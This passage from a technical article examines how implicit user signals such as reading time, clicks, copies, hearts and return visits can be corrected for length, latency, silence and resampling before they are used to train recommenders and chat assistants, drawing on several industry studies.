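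Pinterest's own correction instead divided each person's actions by the number of Pins shown and subtracted that person's usual rate. Division by itself can create a negative association between click rate and returning. If everybody clicked ten times regardless of what they saw, heavy browsers would have the lowest click rates and still return most often. So the reversal is a good reason to distrust raw clicks, but it doesn't show that clicking is bad for people. Saves, deep engagement with varied topics, and exploring from one Pin to related ones stayed positive under both methods, which makes them more credible candidates.

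The team also found that saving a Pin tended to precede longer sessions, and that people returned sooner after longer sessions. They acknowledge that this evidence is observational. In Kleinberg's model, content that is hard to stop consuming can also lengthen sessions, so the link between session length and value must be tested separately.

The live tests are stronger evidence because Pinterest assigned users at random. Rewarding deeper sessions on the home feed raised "successful sessions" by 0.36% and weekly active users by 0.1%. The rise in weekly active users is more informative, because a session counts as successful if it contains any of several actions, and the new system rewarded some of them. A separate reward for interests that were new to the user raised saves by 0.42% and the share of weekly users with two or more uses for Pinterest by 0.18%.

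The first launch of a penalty for Pins that people opened and left within a second improved the overall home-feed figures, but longer measurement showed falling engagement and retention among less regular users. The team found that the meaningful cut-off for these users was nearer half a second. After a second launch with separate cut-offs, daily and weekly use trended upwards in both groups. Evidently, the same action can need a different interpretation for different users, and a favourable average can hide the mistake of using one interpretation for everyone.

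### Asking people whether they will return

Meta has also tried asking users about their intentions. In *Retentive Relevance*, Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues asked people, after a recommended video, how likely they were to return to the platform to view more posts like it. They collected 63,708 answers on a five-point scale from 18 countries. They asked other users whether the video was worth their time or matched their interests.

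The researchers then predicted who would come back the next day. Their basic model used each person's recent activity and whether they had liked, shared or commented on the video. Adding the answer about returning raised the AUC from 0.83 to 0.86, and from 0.63 to 0.70 for people with little recorded activity. Neither of the other questions produced a significant gain. Among people with little recorded activity, an answer of "very likely" raised the predicted chance of return by 8.3 percentage points, more than a like, share or comment did.

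One objection is that the question comes close to asking people for the outcome itself. Someone who opens the app every evening can honestly answer "very likely" after almost any video, so the answer may reflect a habit the company hadn't yet recorded rather than the value of the video. This would also explain why the answers helped most for people with a short history.

The live experiment avoids part of this problem. Since few people answer surveys, the team trained a model to predict the answer for each user and video. The ranking system then promoted videos with a high predicted score and demoted those with a low one. Over 14 days, sessions per user rose by 0.030%, with a margin of error of 0.026. That is about one extra session in 3,300, which could come from existing users opening the app more often. Reported content and "not interested" responses changed more, falling by about 1.4%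 and 2.6%, so the clearest benefit was fewer unwelcome videos. Bakhshi and colleagues say that their results don't establish longer-run value for users.

It is better for a chat assistant to ask users about an answer after they have tried it. *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026) proposes a browser tool called BITE that does this.

### Combining signals

A team can learn from several signals at once. Chang, Montazer and colleagues (2026), in *Mend the Measurement Gap*, treat watching, liking, skipping and survey answers on YouTube Shorts as imperfect measurements of the same hidden preference. One part of their model predicts each action from the length of the video, the session, and the user's general tendency to act. A second part explains the remaining variation using three hidden quantities: how much the person consumes, how actively they respond, and whether the response is positive or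 negative.

The split is especially useful for likes. On a standard accuracy measure for rare events, the first part alone scored 0.19, the second alone 0.07, and both together 0.32. The second part's low score is unsurprising, since it only has to explain what the first leaves unexplained. The first part's score shows how much a like depends on who is watching, the same difficulty as with Meta's hearts. When ranking videos, the team leaves out the active-response quantity, because a readiness to react isn't evidence of enjoyment.

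In a 14-day A/B test, the new model raised YouTube's main measure of viewer enjoyment by 2.67% without significant harm to its other checks. The gain isn't a retention result, and it is hard to compare with Pinterest's or Meta's because the paper doesn't define the measure.

### When a signal can stand in for retention

Medical researchers have long faced a similar problem when they judge a drug by an early measurement instead of waiting for survival data. They call the early measurement a *surrogate*. In *When Do Surrogate Metrics Work?*, Chen (2026) states the usual condition as

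E[Y | T, S, X] = E[Y | S, X],

where Y is the later outcome, T the version a user received, S the signal, and X what the company knew about the user beforehand. Once we know the signal and the user's background, knowing the version must not change our expectation of the outcome. In causal terms, the new version may affect retention only through the signal.

Even that causal requirement isn't enough if something unmeasured affects both the signal and retention. Chen gives an example with S = T + U and Y = S + U, where T is 0 for the old version and 1 for the new one. Suppose S is the signal, Y is retention, and U is a user's free time. Under the old version S equals U, so Y is always twice S, and a team would expect one extra unit of signal to bring two extra units of retention. But the new version raises S by one and Y by only one, because half of the signal's apparent effect in the old data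 came from free time, which the new version doesn't change.

The error can also make a harmful change look like an improvement. Suppose half of an assistant's users continue the conversation, and those who do are more likely to be active a week later. A new version gives incomplete answers, so more people have to write again. Judged by the old correlation, this increase would wrongly suggest that more users will be active a week later.

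| | Continue | Active later, if they continued | Active later, if they stopped | Active later, overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old version | 50% | 40% | 30% | 35% |
| Forecast for the new version | 70% | 40% | 30% | 37% |
| Actual result | 70% | 34% | 28% | 32.2% |

Suppose a new version of an assistant gives incomplete answers. More users continue the conversation but fewer come back later, even though those who continue are still more likely to come back than those who stop. Statisticians call this the *surrogate paradox*. *Meta-Analysis of High-Dimensional Surrogate Markers* (2026) lists three conditions that together rule it out: higher values of the signal go with better outcomes, the new version doesn't lower the signal, and at any given value of the signal, users of the new version do at least as well as users of the old one. The example breaks the last condition because incomplete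 answers make both groups less likely to come back. A team can't check this condition from old logs, since they contain no users of the new version.

Statistical checks can miss serious violations even when some outcomes are available. Chen used early customer behaviour to estimate the effect of an email campaign on purchases among 64,000 customers. The estimate was off by about 25%, but a test designed to reveal such errors detected a problem in only 11% of random splits of the data.

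*Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports discussions among 26 experts from online platforms and universities, who said that short-term and long-term effects rarely have opposite signs. The paper cites an analysis of 200 Netflix experiments in which the launch decision after two weeks would have matched the decision after two months 95% of the time. This is reassuring for ordinary product changes, but such comparisons usually follow the same metric over time, which is an easier test than using hearts or clicks to predict retention.

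The known cases where a change's effect on engagement reverses over time tend to involve content quality, which training a chat assistant also changes. When Bing deliberately made its search results worse, people worked harder to refine their queries but gradually came back less often. Facebook removed some of its protections against clickbait for a random group of users. Those users were more active by most measures after a month, but less active after two years. When YouTube demoted "trashy" videos, watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks but had overtaken the comparison group's within three months.

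Past experiments are a better guide than ordinary logs because they show what happened when a company changed something, but they only cover the kinds of change the company has tried. One expert at the workshop described a team that finds a link between activity on day 7 and activity on day 60, then sends everyone a notification every seven days. Day-7 activity rises, but the original link came from people who had their own reasons to return, so the rise may not carry over to day 60. Training a model to maximise a signal is also a new kind of change, so the team needs some experiments that run long enough to measure retention itself.

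## Correcting time-based signals

Reading times, follow-ups within ten minutes and returns within a week all vary for reasons unrelated to preference. Each cause needs its own correction, and some corrections also remove real differences in quality.

| Cause | How it misleads | Correction |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Longer text takes longer to read | Compare replies of similar length |
| Reading speed | Slow readers seem to like everything | Compare with the same user's other times |
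| Idle screen | The clock runs with nobody there | Stop the clock in the background, cap long times |
| Interruption | A phone call looks like careful reading | Cap long times |
| Difficulty | Hard questions need more thought | Compare within one kind of task |
| Position in the session | Ratings can fall late in a chat | Compare replies at similar positions |
| Speed of delivery | People tire of waiting, whatever the reply contains | Log the delay and compare similar delays |
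| Open observation window | Recent users have had no chance to return | Count only users whose window has closed |

How an answer is delivered is the easiest of these factors to overlook. *Worth the Wait?* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) studied compar:IA, a French government website where visitors put a question to two anonymous chat models and vote for the better answer. When a model had answered the same question before, the site randomly either showed the stored answer all at once or let a new one appear word by word. The same text won 57% of its decisive votes when it appeared gradually and 29% when it appeared at once. Separately, when busy servers slowed the first answers, each doubling of the wait lowered the chance of a follow-up question by 1.3 percentage points, from a usual rate of a little over 20%.

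A team that compares a slow reasoning model with a quick one by counting follow-up messages will mistake some impatience with the wait for dislike of the answers. Displaying a response gradually also makes reading time harder to measure, because people read while the model is still writing. Reading time measured from the first word includes the model's writing time, but starting at the last word misses much of the reading.

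### Length

Research on video apps has focused most on length, because long videos collect more watch time whether or not people enjoy them. Zheng, Yi and colleagues (2022) found in *DVR* that always recommending the longest videos collected almost as much watch time as the best of seven trained recommendation models. Dividing watch time by length favors short videos instead, because people watch a larger share of them.

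Zheng and his co-authors instead compare each viewing with others of similar length. Their *watch-time gain* is

(t − group mean) / group standard deviation,

where t is the time watched and the group contains all viewings of videos of about that length. The same formula works for reading, as in this invented example.

| | 60-word reply | 300-word reply |
|---|---|---|
| Time read | 18 s | 45 s |
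| Usual time for that length | 12 ± 4 s | 50 ± 10 s |
| Seconds per word | 0.30 | 0.15 |
| Corrected score | +1.5 | −0.5 |

Readers spent more time on the long reply, but the correction ranks the short one first because its reading time was longer than usual for its length and the long reply's wasn't. Seconds per word would also rank the short reply first, but it would favour short replies in general, since an ordinary 60-word reply gets 0.20 seconds per word and an ordinary 300-word reply gets 0.17.

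A few extremely long times can distort the mean and standard deviation. Suppose 99 people read the short reply in an average of 12 seconds, with a standard deviation of 4, and one more person leaves it open for half an hour. The mean rises to about 30 seconds and the standard deviation to about 178, so the z-score of the 18-second reading drops from +1.5 to −0.07.

Ranking watch times avoids this. *Deconfounding Duration Bias in Watch-time Prediction for Video Recommendation* (Zhan, Pei and colleagues, 2022) introduces D2Q, which sorts videos by length into groups with equal numbers of viewings and replaces each watch time with its percentile in its group. In a group of 100 viewings, one abandoned screen moves the other percentiles by at most about one point. D2Q then trains a single model to predict the percentile. Narrower groups remove more of the effect of length but leave fewer viewings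 in each. D2Q put 70.8% of pairs of viewings in the right order by watch time with one group, 71.5% with 30 groups and 71.2% with 100 groups.

In a 24-hour live test on the Chinese video app Kuaishou, a refined version of D2Q raised watch time by 0.746% over a model that predicted seconds directly. Likes, follows, shares and comments didn't change significantly. This is good evidence that the method forecasts watch time better, but weak evidence about preference, because D2Q turns the predicted percentile back into seconds before it ranks the videos. An average long video can still outrank a short one that the viewer would like unusually well. A team that wants to learn preferences should rank videos by the percentile instead.

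DVR does rank by the corrected score. With one standard recommendation model, switching the training target from watch time to watch-time gain cut the share of 60-second videos, the longest in the data, from 52% of recommendations to 18%. The full method, described below, also recommended about 7% fewer videos that people left within two seconds. Zheng and colleagues ran these tests on old logs and left live tests for later.

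Both methods remove information about which answer lengths users prefer. If people prefer 60-word answers to 300-word ones, the scores can't show it because they average zero in each length group, so the team has to ask users.

### Two newer methods for watch time

In *Relative Advantage Debiasing for Watch-Time Prediction in Short-Video Recommendation*, Liu, Han and colleagues (2025) at ByteDance, TikTok's owner, give each viewing two watch-time percentiles. One compares it with other people's viewings of the same video, and the other with the same person's viewings of videos of similar length. To combine the percentiles, they convert each to a score on the normal distribution, add the scores, divide by √2 and convert the result back to a percentile. Two 84th percentiles combine into a 92nd. This formula treats the two percentiles as independent evidence, although both come from a single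 viewing, so the combined percentile is useful for ranking but probably overstates the strength of the evidence.

On public data from Kuaishou, the combined method's average error in predicting watch time was about 9% lower than D2Q's. In live tests, it raised watch time by 0.32%, cut skips by 0.86% and raised the number of days people used the app by 0.03%. The paper gives no margins of error for these figures.

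Ranking each watch time against other viewings of the same video removes the effects of the video's length and popularity, but also of its quality, so the best and worst videos both average the 50th percentile. This is acceptable for a recommender, because the percentile still shows who likes a video more than other people do. For a chat assistant, it would erase the differences between good and bad replies that training is supposed to learn from. Few replies reach many users word for word, so a chat assistant can use only the comparison with the same user's other times.

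*DADF* (Yang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) corrects the forecasts of a watch-time model that is already in use and too expensive to replace. It leaves that model unchanged and trains a second model to multiply each forecast by a correction factor. If the first model predicts 20 seconds and the person watches for 30, the factor for that viewing is 1.5. The second model learns to predict this factor from information about the user and the video, and from predictions of other actions. It has separate components for different ranges of video length.

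The existing forecasts were too high for viewings that turned out short and too low for those that turned out long. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that any sensible forecast of a partly unpredictable quantity does this, so they try to correct only the part of the error they can predict in advance. Across seven first-stage models and two public datasets, the average error fell by 4.3%. With D2Q as the first stage, it fell by only 0.4% on one dataset and 0.1% on the other, which suggests that D2Q had left little for a second model to correct. In three live tests at Kuaishou, the method raised average time per device by 0.65%, 0.24% and 0.20%, and the company then introduced it for all its traffic.

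DADF uses length to choose the correction but, according to its paper, doesn't estimate interest independently of length. A team that trained a chat model on DADF's output would be training it on a more accurate forecast of a biased signal. All four papers test their methods against viewing behaviour, and none of their headline results shows whether the corrected scores agree better with what viewers say they like.

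### User, task and position in the session

Twelve seconds on a short reply may be a long time for one user and a short time for another. Kaon's *From Single-Turn RLHF to Temporal Preference Learning*, a post about training models for companion and story-writing apps, recommends ranking each reading time against the same user's other times, or even within the same session. It also recommends absolute limits for all users. A lower limit is necessary because someone who skims every reply for a second or two still has a top tenth of reading times, and nobody reads 300 words in two seconds. An upper limit is necessary because a user who spends ten minutes on a 60-word reply has probably stepped away.

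Liu and colleagues at ByteDance prove that, after rescaling, each user's percentile labels always average one half. They count this as an advantage, since viewing habits can no longer distort the labels. But it also means that a user who found every answer excellent has the same average label as a user who found every answer useless.

A general improvement can disappear in the same way. If a new version makes every reply more worth reading, but the team ranks the new reading times only against each other, the average rank is still one half. The team can avoid this by ranking the new times against the user's times from before the change.

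Percentiles also magnify trivial differences. If one user's times all lie between 7.9 and 8.1 seconds, their labels still spread from 0 to 1, as they would for a user whose times range from 2 to 40 seconds. Many users also have too few records for a personal ranking. In the Kuaishou data, the least active tenth had no more than ten viewings each, so a single viewing could shift a percentile by ten points. In some tests, Liu and colleagues grouped users with similar characteristics into ten clusters and ranked viewings within each cluster. A product could do the same for new users and switch to personal percentiles as their records grow.

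A question about tax law takes more thought than one about cinema times, and comparing replies within one kind of task corrects for that difference. But a reply can also be hard to read because it is muddled. If a team adjusts for the difficulty of the reply, it compares muddled replies with other muddled replies and hides the fault it wanted to detect. The adjustment should therefore use only the question and other facts that predate the answer. Adjusting for length breaks this rule, since the model chooses the length. Builders accept losing some information about quality because padding is such an easy way to raise reading time.

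Position in the session raises the same problem. In *Offline Policy Evaluation of Multi-Turn LLM Health Coaching with Real Users* (2025), ratings of an AI health coach averaged 4.36 in the first five turns of a conversation and 4.12 from the fifteenth turn on. The coach's use of its software tools also fell, from a peak of 70% around turns 5 to 10 to 26% in the late turns, so its answers may really have become worse. Raising all late ratings by a quarter of a point to close the gap would hide any such decline.

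Comparing two versions of a model at the same position in a conversation is safer, but not perfectly safe. If one version drives unhappy users away early, only its satisfied users will be left to rate the fifteenth turn.

### Idle time

An app can stop counting time when the user switches to another window or the screen locks. An unattended laptop with the chat still open is harder to detect. Kaon combines clicks, scrolling, reading times and density of activity to filter out such cases.

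A motionless mouse is, on its own, weak evidence that someone has stopped reading. Chang and colleagues' mouse-and-gaze study found that the mouse followed the eyes closely on medium and long replies, where people had to scroll, but only weakly on short ones. A rule that counted ten seconds without mouse movement as idle would therefore discard reading time, mostly on short replies, and bring back the bias towards length. The study also estimated when people were typing their next question and separated that time from reading time. A chat product can do this more simply by recording the first keystroke.

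A user who is interrupted while reading a reply can take as long as one who is thinking carefully about it. Discarding all long times would remove the most attentive readers along with the interrupted ones. A less drastic option is to cap reading times, for example by treating any time above the 95th percentile for replies of that length as equal to the 95th percentile.

### When leaving means success

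People leave when an answer is bad, but also when they have what they need. A team that labels every exit as a failure will penalize its model for solving problems quickly.

Kaon's post describes a way to separate natural endings from abrupt exits. The builders look for signs that the conversation had reached a conclusion, such as a farewell, the end of a story or a finished task. They also filter out idle time and visits with little purpose. They then give a negative label only to abrupt exits without a conclusion.

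In a live test, a model trained on cleaned reading times, continued chats and return visits raised seven-day retention among new users by 14.6% (±3.9). The training also included measures against padding and shallow engagement, so we can't tell how much the treatment of exits contributed. Kaon doesn't report how often its detector is wrong.

Relying on farewells alone to detect natural endings would miss most of them. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* searched conversations for 60 farewell expressions, including abbreviations and misspellings. Farewells appeared in 11.5% of conversations with Flourish, a wellness companion, and in 23.2% of those with Cleverbot, an older chatbot. The share exceeded half only in long conversations. People have even less reason to say goodbye to an assistant they use for tasks such as fixing a spreadsheet.

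A detector also needs to identify when the user said goodbye, so that messages sent afterward don't count as ordinary continuation. In the same paper's experiments with 3,300 American adults, manipulative replies to a goodbye raised activity after it by up to 14 times, driven by anger and curiosity, not enjoyment.

Errors in the detector can steer training. Suppose 800 of 1,000 users leave satisfied and 200 leave frustrated, and the detector works fairly well on the current version. A new version then ends every reply with a line such as "Glad that's sorted, take care!", which the detector often mistakes for a real conclusion.

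| | Current version | Version with the closing line |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfied exits labelled abrupt | 240 of 800 | 40 of 800 |
| Frustrated exits labelled abrupt | 180 of 200 | 40 of 200 |
| Negative labels in total | 420 | 80 |

More than half of the current version's negative labels are on conversations that went well, so training on them favours replies that leave something open. The new version produces 81% fewer negative labels, even though just as many users leave frustrated. Training on those labels would therefore favour the closing line, and the team might mistake the drop for progress.

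The detector should use only the user's actions, such as writing "that worked" or copying the formula, and not the model's own words. A model can still learn to get users to produce these signs, so someone should read a random sample of exits from each new version of the model and check whether the detector's error rate has changed. When the detector's confidence is low, leaving an exit unlabelled is better than labelling it a failure, although missing labels also cause problems.

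### Observation windows that are still open

Suppose a product gains 1,000 users a day for 14 days, and 40% of them are active on the seventh day after they joined. By the end of the fourteenth day, the 7,000 users from the first week have reached their seventh day, and 2,800 of them were active on it. The 7,000 from the second week haven't reached theirs yet. If an analyst counts them as lost and divides 2,800 by all 14,000 users, retention appears to be 20%.

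The error is worse when a company introduces a new version gradually. Say the new version gets 500 new users a day in the first week and 1,500 a day in the second, and its true retention is also 40%. Only 3,500 of its 14,000 users have reached their seventh day, and 1,400 of those came back. Its retention appears to be 10%, half the old version's apparent retention, though the true rates are equal.

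The remedy is to include only users who joined early enough for their window to have closed, and to use the same joining dates for both versions. Whether a user is included must depend only on the joining date. If retention means any return within seven days, including recent users who have already returned but excluding those who haven't yet inflates the rate, because any recent users who fail to return are among those excluded.

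Waiting a week for every user wastes some information, and *survival analysis*, a family of methods from medical statistics, can recover part of it. The analyst estimates the chance of a first return on each day, using everyone who has been under observation for that long and hasn't yet returned. The share who return by day 7 is then

1 − (1 − r₁)(1 − r₂) … (1 − r₇),

where r₁ is the chance of returning on the first day, r₂ the chance on the second day for those who didn't return on the first, and so on. If r₁ is 20% and r₂ is 10%, the share back by the second day is 1 − 0.8 × 0.9, or 28%. A user who joined three days ago contributes to the first three factors only. The method assumes that recent users will behave like earlier ones, which may be wrong after an advertising campaign or during a holiday.

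Short windows need the same correction. If a training log stops at noon and the signal is a follow-up within ten minutes, many replies from the last ten minutes will be mislabeled "no follow-up". These replies are a small fraction of a month's data but a large fraction of an hourly update.

### Checking that the cleaning worked

One check is to compare the cleaned signal with a small set of explicit ratings that weren't used to design the corrections. The team can take pairs of replies where users clearly rated one higher, and count how often the raw time and the cleaned score each favour that one. Suppose that, of 500 pairs, the raw time is right in 58% and the cleaned score in 62%. The two disagree on 100 pairs, of which the cleaned score gets 60 right and the raw time 40. That split is about as uneven as chance would plausibly produce. With a few hundred ratings, the team can therefore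 detect a correction that does serious harm, but can't decide fine choices such as whether to use 20 length groups or 30. The team also shouldn't expect near-perfect agreement, since even Chang and colleagues' combined mouse and gaze records didn't come close to it.

The other check is whether the cleaned score still depends on length. A correlation near zero is a good start, but it can miss a curved relation. If medium-length replies score high and both short and long ones score low, the correlation may be zero even though length matters a great deal. DVR builds a stricter test into its training. It trains a second model to predict a video's length from the score, and trains the main model to produce scores that make this prediction inaccurate. For checking alone, it is enough to fit such a predictor to the finished scores and test whether it predicts length on new data better than always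 guessing the average.

However, removing all correlation with length from a score may also remove some useful information. In the health-coaching study, longer messages received slightly better ratings, with a correlation of 0.07. If a product's own ratings show a similar link in a large enough sample, the team can add back a length term just big enough to match it.

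## Handling silence and unrepresentative feedback

Every reply shown to a user has a reading time, but very few get a heart, a thumbs-up or a copy. Someone who likes an answer about a spreadsheet formula will usually just use the formula, which leaves the same log as if they had disliked the answer and given up. The *propensity*, the probability that a user reacts to a reply they like, varies with the task, since people often copy a factual answer but rarely a line of small talk. It also varies between people, so the users who react may have different tastes from those who don't.

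Suppose 100 of a product's 1,000 users are enthusiasts who react to half of the replies they like, and the other 900 react to one in a hundred of the replies they like. Most of the enthusiasts prefer a chatty style, and most of the others prefer a terse one.

| | Chatty reply | Terse reply |
|---|---|---|
| Enthusiasts who like it | 80 | 40 |
| Other users who like it | 360 | 630 |
| Everyone who likes it | 440 | 670 |
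| Expected reactions from enthusiasts | 40 | 20 |
| Expected reactions from other users | 3.6 | 6.3 |
| All expected reactions | 43.6 | 26.3 |

More users like the terse reply, but the chatty one gets two thirds more reactions. A team that knew both propensities could correct this by dividing each group's reactions by its propensity. *Learning from Positive and Unlabeled Data under the Selected At Random Assumption* (2018) describes this kind of scaling. For the chatty reply, 40/0.5 + 3.6/0.01 gives the right total of 440. But one reaction more or fewer from an ordinary user then changes the total by 100. In practice, the team also has to estimate the propensities.

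### Estimating silent approval

*Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, which appeared at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, introduces a method for this called ImplicitRM. It treats recorded feedback as a product,

Y = Y* · T,

where Y* is 1 if the user likes the reply, T is 1 if the user is in a position to act, and Y is 1 if the log shows a copy. A copy therefore requires both. This gives four groups, and only one of them leaves a trace.

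ImplicitRM trains one model to estimate the probability of liking, y, and another to estimate the propensity, t. A copied reply certainly belongs to the first group in the table below. For an uncopied reply, the method uses Bayes' rule to assign probabilities to the other three groups. The last column assumes y = 0.6 and t = 0.2 and omits a small smoothing term.

| Group | Y* | T | Y | Probability if uncopied | Example |
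|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liked, and the user acts | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Disliked by a user who would have acted | 0 | 1 | 0 | (1 − y)t / (1 − yt) | 0.09 |
| Liked in silence | 1 | 0 | 0 | y(1 − t) / (1 − yt) | 0.55 |
| Disliked in silence | 0 | 0 | 0 | (1 − y)(1 − t) / (1 − yt) | 0.36 |

Here silence reduces the estimated chance of liking only slightly, from 0.60 to 0.55. If the propensity were 0.9, as it might be for a request to write an email, silence would reduce the estimate to 0.13.

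These probabilities become training labels. The loss for the liking model is

−[w · log y + (1 − w) · log(1 − y)],

where w is 1 for a copied reply and 0.55 for the uncopied one in the example. The loss for the propensity model has the same form, with t in place of y and a label of 1 for a copied reply and 0.09 for the uncopied one. Training alternates between computing the labels and updating both models, so the labels change as the estimates do.

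ImplicitRM tested its method on three public datasets of rated replies. It counted a rating on the favourable side of the median as liking, simulated which replies users would copy, and checked how well each method recovered the hidden ratings. The table gives R², the share of the variation in liking that a method explains.

| Method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silence counts as dislike | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.55 |
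| Best rival on that dataset | 0.28 | 0.48 | 0.75 |
| ImplicitRM | 0.31 | 0.52 | 0.79 |

Treating silence as dislike is clearly a poor choice, but older methods already achieved most of the improvement over it. On two of the datasets, a competing method had a lower average absolute error than ImplicitRM.

These tests used simulated copying, not real user behavior. The action variable T was always 1 for a liked reply and 1 half the time for a disliked one, and the team then hid a random share of the liked replies' copies. Disliked replies never count as copied, so every liked reply has the same chance of a copy. The tests therefore leave out the situation that motivates the method, in which people copy facts but not small talk. Freezing the propensity model cut R² on PKU-SafeRLHF from 0.79 to 0.65, which the team takes as evidence that propensities differ between replies, but freezing the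 estimate at a wrong value could also lower R².

They also used the resulting reward models to train a 7-billion-parameter model for safety. An automatic judge rated 93% of its replies to one set of harmful requests as safe with ImplicitRM, against 84% when silence was treated as dislike. But in that dataset, a reply counted as "liked" if it had a low harm rating. Real users often dislike a refusal even when it is right, so training on ordinary copy logs might well have made the model less safe.

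### Why silence remains ambiguous

The paper proves that the liking loss is unbiased, meaning that on average it equals the loss a team would compute if it could see every user's true preference. The proof assumes that the probabilities of the four groups are correct, but calculating them correctly requires already knowing how likely users are to like each reply and to act on it.

Training may not fix a bad starting point. Suppose users copy 12% of a certain kind of reply. If the model starts with y = 0.6 (the probability that a user likes the reply) and t = 0.2 (the probability that a user who likes it copies it), the average label for liking is 0.12 × 1 + 0.88 × 0.545 = 0.60, so the estimate doesn't change. If it starts with y = 0.3 and t = 0.4, the average label is 0.30, and the estimate again doesn't change. Both pairs multiply to 0.12, so they fit the log equally well, even though most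 users like the reply in the first case and most don't in the second.

*Double logistic regression approach to biased positive-unlabeled data* (Furmańczyk, Mielniczuk and colleagues, 2022) calls separating liking from propensity "clearly impossible in general". It proves that the two can be separated if each follows a logistic curve, which is a fairly restrictive assumption. Even then, the data would yield two curves without showing which one describes liking. ImplicitRM has the same symmetry, because exchanging y and t exchanges its two losses.

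*Joint empirical risk minimization for instance-dependent positive-unlabeled data* (Rejchel, Teisseyre and Mielniczuk, 2023) distinguishes the liking formula from the propensity formula by assuming that the observed features have larger total weights in the liking formula. Its procedure also treats the two differently. It estimates the propensity from the labelled examples and the unlabelled ones that look most likely to be positive, then updates the estimate of liking. The procedure matched or beat earlier methods on 20 datasets. However, a chat product may not satisfy the assumption about weights, because whether a user copies a reply may depend on its format much more strongly than liking does.

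ImplicitRM also assumes that liking and acting are independent once the prompt and the reply are known. The opening example violates this assumption because the enthusiasts who like the chatty reply are also the people who react. Average propensity there is 5.9%, so multiplying it by average liking predicts that 2.6% of users will react to the chatty reply and 4.0% to the terse one, but the actual figures are 4.4% and 2.6%. ImplicitRM's models can't account for these differences between users because they take only the prompt and the reply as input.

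More logs of the same kind won't separate how many users liked a reply from how likely they were to react if they did. Research on search engines has a similar difficulty separating a result's relevance from the chance that a user looked at it, and *Unidentified and Confounded?* (2025) notes that logs may be unsuitable for this if the engine never swaps documents between positions. For a chat product, the most direct solution is to ask a random sample of users whether they liked a reply. If 60% liked it and 12% copied it, the propensity to copy a liked reply is about 0.2. Survey respondents may also be unusual, so the team should check whether they copy and react about as often as other users.

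### Correcting for resampled data

Meta's heart classifier overestimates the chance that a message gets a heart because Han and colleagues raised the share of messages with hearts from about 0.1% to 10% for training.

Phelps, Lizotte and Woolford (2024), in *Using Platt's scaling for calibration after undersampling*, give a formula that corrects this. If a team keeps all the positive examples but only a share π₀ of the negative ones, then

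p = γπ₀ / (1 − γ + γπ₀),

where γ is the model's output and p is the probability in live traffic. It is easier to see with odds, because the formula simply multiplies the odds by π₀. Meta's resampling multiplied the odds of a heart by 111, so π₀ is 1/111. Duplicating hearts instead of discarding other messages changes the odds in the same way.

| Model output | Odds in training data | Odds in live traffic | Chance of a heart in live traffic |
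|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.11 | 0.001 | 0.1% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.009 | 0.9% |
| 0.9 | 9 | 0.081 | 7.5% |

The correction matters when a team forecasts how many hearts a new version will get. The team needs to correct each score before averaging, because the same raw average can produce different forecasts. Replies from Meta's baseline model had an average raw score of 0.022 on a fixed set of prompts. The forecast would be hearts on 0.02% of replies if every reply had scored 0.022, but about 0.09% if 99 replies in 100 had scored 0.013 and one had scored 0.9.

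The formula is exact only for a model that has learned the resampled data perfectly. An alternative is to fit the correction to held-out data with the natural share of hearts, commonly by *Platt scaling*, which fits a logistic regression to the model's output. Phelps and colleagues prove that this regression can't properly correct even a perfect model if its input is the probability, but can if its input is the log of the odds. For the heart model, the ideal correction would then be to subtract 4.71, the natural logarithm of 111, from the log of the odds.

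Resampling must also change only the share of positives. Liu (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Resampling*, studied a method that creates new positive examples by blending existing ones, and found that the formula doesn't work there because the blends change what a positive example looks like. Recalibrating on held-out data reduced the average gap between predicted and actual frequencies from 0.061 to 0.021. The study used decision-tree models on small tables, but a language-model team could make a similar mistake by adding hearts from machine-written conversations, or by keeping only the clearest examples of replies without hearts.

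The held-out set has to be large, because 100,000 ordinary Meta AI replies would contain only about 100 hearts. That is enough to estimate the overall rate to within about 20%, but not to check the model's accuracy for each kind of conversation.

### Four biases in models of user signals

Even a well-calibrated model may predict reactions for the wrong reasons. Nie and colleagues report four such biases in their signal models, which predict what users of Meta's AI characters would do. They limited the signal models to helping rank candidate replies for the training set, partly because version 12 of their model had failed in live tests. They tested no separate remedy for any of the biases, so the remedies below are mostly proposals.

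Late feedback makes clarifying questions look worse than final answers. A team could share the label among all the replies that led to the answer, but this would also reward pointless questions that came before a good answer. Leaving clarifying questions unlabelled is safer because it at least stops the model from learning that they are bad.

Thumbs-ups also cluster at the end of conversations, where thanks, flattery and good wishes are common. Han and colleagues similarly found that messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to get a heart. Comparing replies at similar positions in a session, which helps with reading times, should help here too. A farewell would then get a high score only if it was better than other farewells. Removing farewells from the data is riskier, since the reward model would then have to score the policy's farewells without having trained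 on any.

The third bias comes from differences between tasks. The ratio of positive to negative labels differs greatly between romantic role-play and image generation, for example, so a model can predict reactions fairly well just by identifying the task. Suppose two tasks are equally common and get a thumbs-up on 5% and 1% of replies. A model that scores replies by task alone would rank a reply with a thumbs-up above one without it 67% of the time. The remedy is to give each task the same share of positive labels in training and to measure accuracy within each task.

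Han and colleagues took a public set of paired replies, kept one reply at random from each pair, and trained a model to predict whether annotators had preferred it. This model picked the better of two replies only about 3% less accurately than a model trained on the full pairs, so a model can learn to compare replies from separate labels. But random selection gave every kind of prompt about the same share of positive labels, which doesn't happen with real reactions, so the experiment provides little evidence about how serious the task bias is.

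Finally, the signal models relied too heavily on the user's mood in earlier turns. If someone has just written "you're amazing", a thumbs-up is likely whatever the next reply contains. A team could train a second model to predict the signal from the conversation without the final reply, then score the reply by the difference between the two predictions. This would stop cheerful conversations from crowding out others when the team picks its highest-scoring examples across many prompts, but it wouldn't change the ranking of replies to the same prompt.

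Nie and colleagues tested a related problem, the carry-over of style. They removed all emojis from the reward model's input, but the average number of emojis per reply still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps, because the policy imitated earlier turns in the conversation. Cleaning the reward model's input is evidently not enough if the policy's input still contains the old style. The team later also removed overused phrases from the training prompts and examples, and they report 60% fewer repetitive phrases in live traffic.

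### Learning from what users write next

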